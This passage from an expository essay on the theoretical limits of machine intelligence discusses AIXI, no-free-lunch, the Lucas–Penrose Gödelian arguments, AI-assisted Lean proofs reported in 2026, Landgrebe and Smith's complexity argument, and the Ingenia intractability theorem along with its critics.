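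No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, so a cleverer formula would not avoid the problem. Given any program P that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a programmer can make a short addition so that the new program runs P at each step and prints the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, and P is wrong about every bit of it. Solomonoff's method avoids this failure only because no program can carry it out. Any learner that runs on a real computer must fail in some computable environments.

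### AIXItl: the best program within a limit

Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most time t to choose each action. It works as follows:

1. Before the first action, write out every possible proof up to some fixed length. Keep each program for which one of them proves that it never overestimates its own future reward.
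2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. At every step, run each remaining program for time t. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate.

There are about 2^l programs to run, so each step takes time on the order of t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, which is only about twelve characters of text, there are already far too many programs for any computer to run in a useful time. Useful programs are far longer than that, and every extra bit doubles the time. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

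By its own estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. It may miss programs that act well but whose estimates lack such a proof. Hutter concluded that he had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions", though he conceded that these are highly complicated. In practice, most of the difficulty lies in these questions. For example, AIXI needs very little data to decrypt a message, because a short program can find the key by trying every possibility. That program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but AIXI's definition does not take running time into account. AIXI therefore shows how much an agent could learn from a given amount of data, which may be far more than any real machine could.

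### The Monte Carlo version and its games

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent that gave up universality and ran on an ordinary workstation. It used a mixture of prediction trees instead of all programs, with more weight on simpler trees. Each tree estimated the next bit from the most recent bits of the history (up to 96 in the tests). The agent sampled possible futures at random (the "Monte Carlo" in the title) instead of searching them all, and it spent more of its samples on actions that had looked promising so far.

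Nobody gave the agent the rules of the games. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Finding the gold earns 10 points and finding the tiger loses 100. The agent can give up 1 point to listen, which correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. After one listen, opening the apparently safe door loses 6.5 points on average. If a second listen agrees with the first, opening that door gains about 6.7 points on average, so a good player listens at least twice.

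With enough practice, the agent came close to the best possible play in this game and seven other small ones, including mazes, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and poker with three cards. It needed 2,500 steps of practice for one of the mazes, 500,000 for tic-tac-toe and five million for poker.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent could sense only adjacent walls and some signs of nearby food and visible ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are harmless.

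This is generality on a small scale, since one learning method worked on nine different games. But Veness and colleagues set the length of the agent's memory, its planning depth and its rate of random exploration separately for each game. They also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

### No free lunch

A person would need far less practice at tic-tac-toe, largely because people already know about boards, opponents and taking turns. The no-free-lunch theorem concerns what happens without such prior knowledge. In the version for learning, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen cases if every possible labelling of the cases is equally likely.

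Three points in a row each have the label 0 or 1. Two learners see the first two labels and guess the third. The "copier" guesses that it is the same as the second, and the "contrarian" guesses that it is different.

| Labels | Copier's guess | Contrarian's guess | Who is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | Copier |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | Contrarian |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | Contrarian |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | Copier |
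| 100 | 0 | 1 | Copier |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | Contrarian |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | Contrarian |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | Copier |

Each learner is right in four cases out of eight. Any other rule would do equally well, because for any first two labels, the third is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Now suppose that regular labellings are more common. If 000 and 111 each occur 30 per cent of the time and the other six labellings share the rest equally, the copier is right about 73 per cent of the time and the contrarian about 27 per cent.

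The theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure because it weights environments unequally, but that leaves open whether the real world is more like their weighting or the theorem's equal one. Under an equal weighting, nearly all worlds are noise, with no pattern to learn. With 100 points instead of three, fewer than one labelling in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than a plain list of its labels. Our world is clearly different, since objects persist and the same physical laws hold from one day to the next. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, and people learn, so it cannot rule out human-level intelligence.

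It does rule out a learner that has no assumptions and still does better than chance. AIXI assumes that environments with shorter programs are more likely, which is a weak assumption and leaves a great deal to learn from experience. Stronger assumptions speed up learning where they are true and hinder it where they are false. Sometimes an agent needs them to survive. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. The robot cannot learn from this mistake, so its builders must give it some initial ability to look after itself, much as animals have reflexes.

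### Two objections to the ideal

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, so preferring short programs still requires choosing a machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program for a task by at most the interpreter's length. For pure prediction, the change therefore causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. For AIXI, however, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of machine can ruin the agent's performance. In 2003 Hutter had thought that AIXI, too, depended only "slightly" on the choice.

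For any computable rule of behaviour, such as "never move", there is a machine on which a very short program describes a world that is normal as long as the agent obeys the rule, but gives zero reward for ever after a single breach. If this program starts with 99 per cent of the weight and rewards lie between 0 and 1, breaking the rule is worth at most 0.01 on average, so the agent obeys whenever it expects more than that from obeying. Because it obeys, it never sees evidence against the threat. A predictor would recover from such a bad start, since the data arrive whatever it predicts, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions.

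The Legg-Hutter score therefore depends on the machine too. Leike and Hutter showed that any computable agent can score close to the maximum on some machine, while an AIXI that uses a different machine can score close to the minimum. An earlier proof had shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every agent, even one that never moves, so it does not distinguish AIXI from the others.

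The machines in these proofs are contrived, and a natural one might cause no trouble. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats a suggestion by Legg and Hutter to use the universal machine with the fewest internal states. But nobody has shown that this would make the agent behave well, and Leike and Hutter saw no way yet to decide which machine is right. Extra exploration helps, because an agent that sometimes breaks the rule will find out that the threat is empty. But it would also lead the agent into real traps. Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from the environments that matter and training a predictor on it. This is probably the best practical answer, but it gives up the idea of an unbiased agent.

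The other objection is that AIXI cannot be part of the world it models. All its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can describe a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. In the theory, the agent sits outside its environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. A real agent runs on hardware that its own actions can damage, and it may have to deal with other agents trying to predict it. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and colleagues, in which the agent is embedded in its environment and can reason about other universal agents. This extension answers the theoretical objection, but turning the theory into practical algorithms is still difficult.

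### An endpoint that machines approach from below

Despite these problems, Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the endpoint of their scale of machine intelligence, above both AGI and artificial superintelligence. No machine can reach it, but some algorithms come closer as they get more computing power. The simplest of these need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily. Because AIXI is a way of learning rather than a trained system, it is fair to compare it with the whole procedure that trains a language model, or to compare a trained model with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

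Genewein and colleagues also see a resemblance between AIXI and current methods. Training a large model to predict internet text is a limited form of Solomonoff's prediction over many tasks, and developers then add planning and search to make an agent. They take this as some reason to think that the current approach could go far beyond human level, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also concede that AIXI theory is not the main source of modern progress, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a design for a modern engine. The comparison is fair, except that engineers can measure an engine's efficiency against the theoretical maximum, whereas nobody can calculate a real system's exact Legg-Hutter score or exactly how far it falls below AIXI's.

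Genewein and colleagues list six limits on any superintelligence. Some of them would apply even to an agent with AIXI's unlimited computing power.

| Limit | What it restricts | Would it apply to AIXI? |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of signals, the energy cost of erasing information, the speed of computation (Bremermann's limit), and the information that fits into a finite space with finite energy (the Bekenstein bound) | Not to its calculations, which the theory treats as free |
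| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace | Yes |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter are possible with finite space and energy, and how fast anyone can build them | Yes |
| Ignorance | Prediction and control, because knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision | Yes |
| Complexity theory | Problems that take too long to solve, at least in the worst case | No |
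| Logic | Questions that no program can answer, such as the halting problem in general | Only partly, since its definition assumes answers that no program can compute |

Human brains are subject to all six, so the list matters mainly for claims about superintelligence. But Genewein and colleagues do not think the list shows whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

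## Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith: arguments that no program can match a mind

Neither a program nor a person can be AIXI, so its impossibility does not rule out human-level machines. A more serious objection is that human minds can do something no program can. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to prove this from mathematical logic. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue instead that the brain is too complex to model, so nobody could ever write a program that matches it. If either argument is correct, faster computers would not solve the problem.

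### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a program can check every step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Gödel proved in 1931 that every consistent system with basic arithmetic leaves some truth unproved. He began by turning formulas into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2 and 1, and using these as powers of the first three primes gives 2^1 × 3^2 × 5^1 = 90. Factorizing 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in a similar way. It is then a question of arithmetic whether one number encodes a proof of the formula encoded by another, and the system can settle each such question by calculation.

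For any such system F, Gödel constructed an arithmetical statement G that amounts to "no number encodes a proof of G in F". If F proved G, some number would encode that proof, and F could confirm this by calculation. F would then also prove that such a number exists, which is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, no number encodes a proof of G in F, and so G is true.

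Adding G as an axiom only produces a larger system with its own Gödel sentence. Gödel's second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph can be formalized in F as a proof of "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent.

### Lucas's argument and the missing premise

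Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argued that people can do what F cannot. Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline:

1. Suppose some program has all the arithmetical ability of a human mathematician. The statements it can establish are the theorems of a formal system F.
2. F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its Gödel sentence G.
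4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that the program cannot, which contradicts the first step.

Lucas described this as a contest. An opponent proposes a machine, and Lucas finds a truth that it cannot prove. If the opponent adds this truth to the machine, Lucas finds another. He does not need to be better than the machine at anything else, because one difference is enough to show that the machine is not equivalent to his mind.

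The mistake is in the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, so the mathematician can't conclude that G is true without knowing that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this point in *Minds and Machines* (1960), a year before Lucas's paper appeared, and noted that the machine can prove the conditional statement too. If F described everything a mathematician can do, it would presumably be too complicated for anyone to tell by looking at it whether it implies a contradiction.

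People have been wrong about much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that seemed evident to him. In 1902, when the second volume of this work was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him describing a contradiction that followed from the axioms.

Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are only mistakes. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including 2 + 2 = 5, whereas people who notice a contradiction correct it. But a program can also make conjectures, look for contradictions and withdraw claims that cause them. The claims it makes along the way are not the theorems of a consistent system, so Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent it from asserting G. Turing had anticipated this in a 1947 lecture: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he added that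 nobody had proved that people are free of such limits, and that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all machines at once.

A similar trap is easy to construct for a person. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. This hardly shows that everyone else has a kind of mind Lucas lacks.

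Paul Benacerraf showed in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) that the argument establishes only that a person cannot at once be a program, know which program it is, and know that this program is consistent. People may still be programs that cannot know enough about themselves to use Gödel's theorem in Lucas's way. Gödel himself was similarly cautious in a 1951 lecture. He concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are arithmetical problems that no human mind could ever solve. He favoured the first possibility but did not claim to have proved it.

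### Penrose's second version

Penrose accepted that the basic argument leaves these gaps. In *Shadows of the Mind* he used it to conclude only that mathematicians do not find truths by an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it never leads to a falsehood. He then argued that the remaining possibilities were implausible. For example, he doubted that natural selection would have given people an unknowable algorithm for advanced mathematics, because advanced mathematics was of no use to their ancestors. His doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that no such algorithm evolved.

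He also offered a version that does not require anyone to inspect F. The philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed it in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). Let Ann be a mathematician:

1. Ann supposes that her mathematical reasoning is exactly that of some program F.
2. She knows that her own reasoning is sound.
3. So, on her supposition, F is sound. The system F′, which is F with her supposition as an extra axiom, is sound too.
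4. She therefore concludes, still on her supposition, that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. But whatever Ann can derive from her supposition, F′ can prove, and a consistent F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
6. The supposition has led to a contradiction, so Ann's reasoning is not that of F, whichever program F is.

This is cleverer than the first version, because Ann infers the soundness of F from her trust in herself. Chalmers showed that her self-trust causes a contradiction on its own. The contradiction arises from the statement S, "Ann never accepts S". If Ann accepted S, it would be false. She is certain that she accepts only truths, so she concludes that she never accepts S. But that conclusion is S, so by reaching it she has accepted S.

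Chalmers's contradiction does not depend on Ann being a program, so it would also arise if her brain did something uncomputable. The natural conclusion is that no reasoner of this kind, human or machine, can be certain that all its reasoning is sound. Penrose's second step is therefore false, and his contradiction gives no reason to reject the supposition in his first step.

The logician Solomon Feferman made a different criticism in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). He found several errors in Penrose's treatment of the logic and doubted that a formal system describes well how mathematicians work. Mathematicians use trial and error, analogies and half-formed intuitions, all of which a list of theorems leaves out. Like Penrose, Feferman found it very implausible that the mind works like a computer, but he thought Penrose's argument did nothing to support that conclusion.

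Penrose at least named a physical process that might be uncomputable. He suggested that gravity causes quantum superpositions, in which a system is in several states at once, to collapse in a way that no program could simulate. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000) that such superpositions would last about 10^-13 seconds, whereas neural processes take a thousandth of a second or more. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and obtained a figure of up to 10^-4 seconds, which is still less than a thousandth of a second. Even if the superpositions lasted longer, that would not show that their collapse is uncomputable.

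If Penrose were right, no ordinary computer could match a mind, but engineers might still build a device that could by using the same physics as the brain. *Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems* builds on Penrose's argument to suggest that noncomputable processes, perhaps quantum ones, might be a path to AGI.

### What AI added in 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If mathematicians relied on a faculty that no program could have, we might expect programs to be poor at mathematical research.

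Much of the checking relied on Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs. A small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's axioms and rules. This check does not depend on how elegant the proof is or who produced it, so mathematicians can be confident in a proof that nobody has yet understood.

The first of these results concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The question, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution on 8 September, which started a debate about how much credit the people involved deserved (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). OpenAI proved that infinite speeds can develop when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It formulated its results fully in Lean, according to the Computational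 Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean*. On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof for the case without an outside force. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used AI heavily and that their proof also has a Lean version.

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods provide. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently no human yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages that Aaronson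 quotes, she complained that the paper was impossible to read without AI's help, and described its central construction as completely new and bizarre.

The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. These points determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge used an internal AI model to produce a proof of a more general version. Tao called the proof enormous and noted that it existed only in Lean, with no human-readable paper.

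A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the hypothesis was proved. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted its statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the code had proved Mathlib's statement, not a subtly different one. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The checkers used an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

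In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters for Lucas's argument because it means the whole proof lies inside one fixed formal system. A program that listed every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually have reached it, though not in any useful time. The obstacle for programs was therefore the combinatorial explosion of possible proofs, which is unrelated to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

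These results do not by themselves refute Lucas and Penrose, who claim that for every program there is some truth that a person can establish and the program cannot. A program could prove a thousand famous theorems without contradicting that claim. A follower of Penrose could also say that the systems produced proofs without showing that they understood them. But Penrose thought that computation could not produce the outward results of human understanding either. He would now have to find the difference between people and programs somewhere other than in the research problems mathematicians care most about. The better reason to reject the argument is still its logical mistake, which was there long before 2026.

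The Riemann checks also illustrate Putnam's point. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false proof, but, as the Lean and Mathlib communities note, this guarantee holds "relative to set theory", meaning that it assumes the usual axioms of set theory are sound. By Gödel's second theorem, set theory cannot prove even its own consistency, if it is consistent. Mathematicians trust it because it is plausible and a century of use has revealed no contradiction. They know, as a machine could, that the checkers are reliable if set theory is sound, and they also have some good evidence that it is sound.

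### Landgrebe and Smith: no model, no machine

Landgrebe and Smith don't need any new physics. They accept that the brain obeys the known physical laws, but deny that anyone can use those laws to predict what it will do. Slightly shortened, their argument is:

1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
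3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore, an AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will never be possible, even at the level of a crow. They distinguish between what is impossible with present technology, under the laws of physics, and for mathematical reasons. They place AGI mainly in the last category, along with a solution to the halting problem, and also compare it to a perpetual motion machine.

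*An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) depends almost entirely on what makes a system "complex". Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as engines, which engineers can model almost exactly. They rely on three properties of complex systems.

| Property | Logic system | Complex system | Claimed consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
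| Phase space: the variables that describe the system | Fixed, as in a steam engine | Variable: a child who learns to swim or play tag can behave in new ways | A model built on the old variables no longer fits |
| Ergodicity: whether the system visits its possible states in regular proportions over time | Ergodic: an engine's pistons keep passing through the same positions | Non-ergodic: children in a playground form patterns that can change at any moment | Past behaviour is not a fair sample of future behaviour |
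| Dependence on context | Low: the solar system would work the same way some light weeks closer to Alpha Centauri | High: some animals change their behaviour when they move to a new environment | A model that works in one setting may fail in another |

Landgrebe and Smith add in their 2022 book that the behaviour of complex systems can depend on much more than their last one or two states, and that errors in an approximate model grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for instance, become less accurate further into the future.

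Landgrebe and Smith argue that these properties are also an obstacle for an AGI that does not copy the brain, because it would still have to deal with complex systems such as people, animals and weather. They claim that nobody can model these systems well enough to prepare a machine for them.

### Does a machine need a perfect theory?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks Landgrebe and Smith set the standard far too high. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he points out that people are not perfect either. Human drivers cause accidents, so a self-driving car that has fewer serious ones is an improvement, even if it sometimes has accidents that no human would. People also cope with a complex world using very incomplete knowledge of it. Rapaport argues that they must ignore most details to act at all, since anyone who tried to consider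 everything would be overwhelmed.

He also distinguishes two senses of "emulate". One machine can produce the same results as another by any method, or it can go through the same internal steps. AGI requires only the first, and its results need only fall within the human range. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

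Flight is also a good test of the fourth premise. Landgrebe and Smith give turbulence as one of the simplest examples of a complex system that can't be modelled mathematically. Yet engineers design aircraft that fly safely through turbulent air without predicting every eddy. They use approximate models, wind tunnels, test flights and safety margins.

Rapaport's other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith never prove the impossibility they claim. The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable works by contradiction and covers every possible program. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof about complex systems. They go through known kinds of model, argue that each falls short, and add that a better kind would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. To show that no such revolution will come, they appeal to the judgment of physicists such as Richard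 Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport observes that this supports the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems perfectly, but not that nobody ever could. He adds that the textbook they rely on for their account of complex systems describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that these systems are incomprehensible.

### Systems that nobody modelled first

A more direct difficulty is that the builders of language models designed a learner, as Turing had suggested, and did so without any mathematical model of the mind.

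Landgrebe and Smith anticipated part of this objection. They replied that a trained network, even GPT-3 with its 175 billion parameters, is still an algorithm running on a computer, and therefore a logic system with an exact mathematical description. They are right, but this doesn't rescue the argument, because the third premise requires a model of the human mind, the system that engineers want to emulate. The parameters describe the machine, and training produced them without anyone first having a theory of how people think. An exact description of the finished machine is therefore no evidence that its builders needed an exact description of a mind.

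Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is an ordinary physical system, so they also give no reason to rule out the existence of a program with human abilities. At most, they show that nobody could derive one from a theory of the brain, but training is a way to find programs that nobody could have derived.

Landgrebe and Smith also reject the idea that intelligence might emerge without design. According to Rapaport, one of their arguments is that machines are not alive, and that to make machines that can survive and reproduce, people would have to engineer life, whose parts are all complex systems themselves. This might be a serious obstacle to building an artificial animal, but it doesn't affect a search carried out in software, where the candidate programs need no metabolism and are copied by the computer.

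Landgrebe and Smith's better argument is that recorded conversations can never give a network a representative sample to learn from, because people keep doing new things in new contexts. They conclude that a model trained on such recordings will fail in some conversation before long. Unlike the claim about emulation, this is a definite prediction about learned systems.

### The prediction about conversation

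In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that chatbots still could not book a room or a flight without extra effort from the customer. They called a machine that responds with human spontaneity over a longer period "unreachable". They expected trained models to fail in ways that people do not, and to fall short of basic human expectations of a conversation. Their examples were asking a routine question in reply to an urgent cry for help and failing to understand a pun.

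ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a few months after the book. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's imitation game with five-minute conversations. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human persona, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Five minutes is not a "longer period", but current models are much stronger than GPT-4.5 and can discuss almost any subject for hours, explain puns, recognize emergencies and book flights.

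Landgrebe and Smith's prediction was partly right. Models still fail in ways that few people would, for example by inventing a source in an otherwise expert answer, or by losing track of something from much earlier in a long conversation. No training set covers every situation, and models often go wrong in unfamiliar ones. But Landgrebe and Smith wrongly inferred that adequate conversation was impossible because training samples are imperfect. Learners can extract regularities from old conversations that remain useful in new ones, even when no fixed probability distribution describes all conversations.

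Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept their core argument in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. A description of this edition presents ChatGPT as a case their arguments already cover, rather than as a counterexample. They could maintain that a fluent model still lacks human intelligence. In the first edition, they had already praised AI's "tremendous successes" in narrow areas such as translation and image recognition.

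However, Landgrebe and Smith cannot easily treat conversation as one more narrow area because, as Rapaport notes, they called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. By that standard, they have to show that current models have not mastered language, and they can no longer use the failures they predicted in 2022 as evidence.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument does support a more modest conclusion, that if nobody can model people and their surroundings exactly, nobody can prove in advance that a machine will behave well in every situation it might meet. They wanted self-driving cars to have the reliability that only mathematical proof provides, and they may be right that this is unattainable in open traffic. That would limit what engineers can guarantee about a general intelligence, but engineers could run into this limit only after building one.

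## A 2024 proof that learning human-like thought from data is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith predicted that a machine trained on recordings of people would never match human abilities, but they had no mathematical proof. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offered one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Unlike Penrose, they grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program with human abilities could exist. They argue that no method of learning from examples of human behaviour could find such a program, or even a rough approximation, in a feasible time. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after the imaginary engineer in their argument.

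### P, NP, BPP and reductions

Suppose a school has to fit 100 exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. Checking a finished timetable is easy, because someone only has to confirm that any two exams with a student in common are in different slots. Finding a timetable that works may be much harder, since there are 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) ways to assign the exams.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, so it includes the question of whether a three-slot timetable exists. Nearly all computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. BPP is like P, except that the program may toss coins and need only be right with probability at least two thirds on every input. Running the program many times and taking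 the majority answer makes errors as rare as anyone wants.

A reduction turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a fast method for the second would also solve the first. For example, adding an exam that clashes with all the others turns any three-slot timetable problem into a four-slot one. The new exam needs its own slot, so the enlarged set fits into four slots exactly when the original set fits into three. Four-slot timetabling is therefore at least as hard as three-slot timetabling. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Three-slot timetabling is NP-complete.

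### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia wants to build a human-like AI using machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which covers the situations people meet and what they do in them. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation written as n bits and b is a behaviour. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Her only other input is K, the length of the longest program she can store.

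Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) the ones a person might show in situation s. With a probability of at least δ(n), Ingenia must produce a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A such that

Pr[A(s) is in B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

where s is a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the chance level. If people might do three of ten possible things, a random guess is human-like 30 per cent of the time. The quantities δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 100 and d = 2, Ingenia would succeed if one attempt in 10,000 gave her a program that scored 30.01 per cent.

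Van Rooij and colleagues made the task this easy on purpose. They reason that if Ingenia can't do it, real engineers with messy data and higher standards can't either.

### From a fast learner to a contradiction

The proof reduces another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to Ingenia's. Here the examples are pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. There is also a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

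- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most k bits always gives the right y.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits is right with a probability above 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−c)), however long it runs. Here c is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 100 and c = 1/2, the limit is about 50.1 per cent.

It may seem easy to tell such different cases apart, but Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that a problem of this kind is NP-hard under reductions that may toss coins. Now suppose Ingenia had a polynomial-time learning method, M. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

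1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human response to it, and set K equal to k. The chance level is then one half.
2. Run M on some examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on new examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the best program.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

In the perfect case there is a good program to find, so M must sometimes return one that beats chance by a detectable margin. Suppose that with n = 100, one run in 100 returns a program that is right 51 per cent of the time. Then the probability that 500 runs include at least one such program is over 99 per cent. In the chance case, no program that short can do better than about 50.1 per cent. Testing each program on a million examples is easily enough to tell 51 per cent from 50.1 per cent. As n grows,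 the number of runs and tests needed grows only polynomially.

The whole procedure would therefore be fast. It would place an NP-hard problem, and so every problem in NP, in BPP. So M cannot exist if NP contains problems outside BPP. The theorem depends on this assumption, which is unproven and slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

### Decoys and tide tables

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one substantial part of it, such as language. They call such systems "decoys". They argue that building the mind in pieces wouldn't help, because engineers who could quickly build and join the pieces would have a fast way to build the whole, which their proof rules out. They also reject the claim that AGI is inevitable, since nobody can promise to find something without a feasible way to search for it.

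They also criticize "makeism", their name for the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. A Radboud University article about their work gives the example of tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone understood the cause. This argument is a good one and doesn't depend on the theorem, because even a machine that imitated people perfectly might not explain how people think.

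The conclusion about AGI does depend on the theorem, and van Rooij and colleagues claim that existing AI systems fail to meet even Ingenia's low standard, which is very hard to believe. Suppose a model has to continue a text with one of 50,000 words, of which a person might plausibly write 100. A random guess would be plausible 0.2 per cent of the time, whereas current models choose a plausible word nearly every time. The theorem is about what happens as situations grow without limit, so van Rooij and colleagues could reply that success at one size doesn't refute it. But for the same reason, the theorem doesn't rule out success at any particular size, and people only meet situations of limited size.

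### Human behaviour or any behaviour at all?

The main flaw in the argument is that D stands for two different things. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy explained this two months later in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a reply that the same journal published in 2026. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. But the reduction feeds M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. M has to work on those examples too, so the appendix requires it to learn "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy points out that this is the task of learning almost anything from examples. The theorem shows that no fast method can do that, which computer scientists had in essence known since the 1980s, but it leaves open whether a fast method can learn from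 human behaviour.

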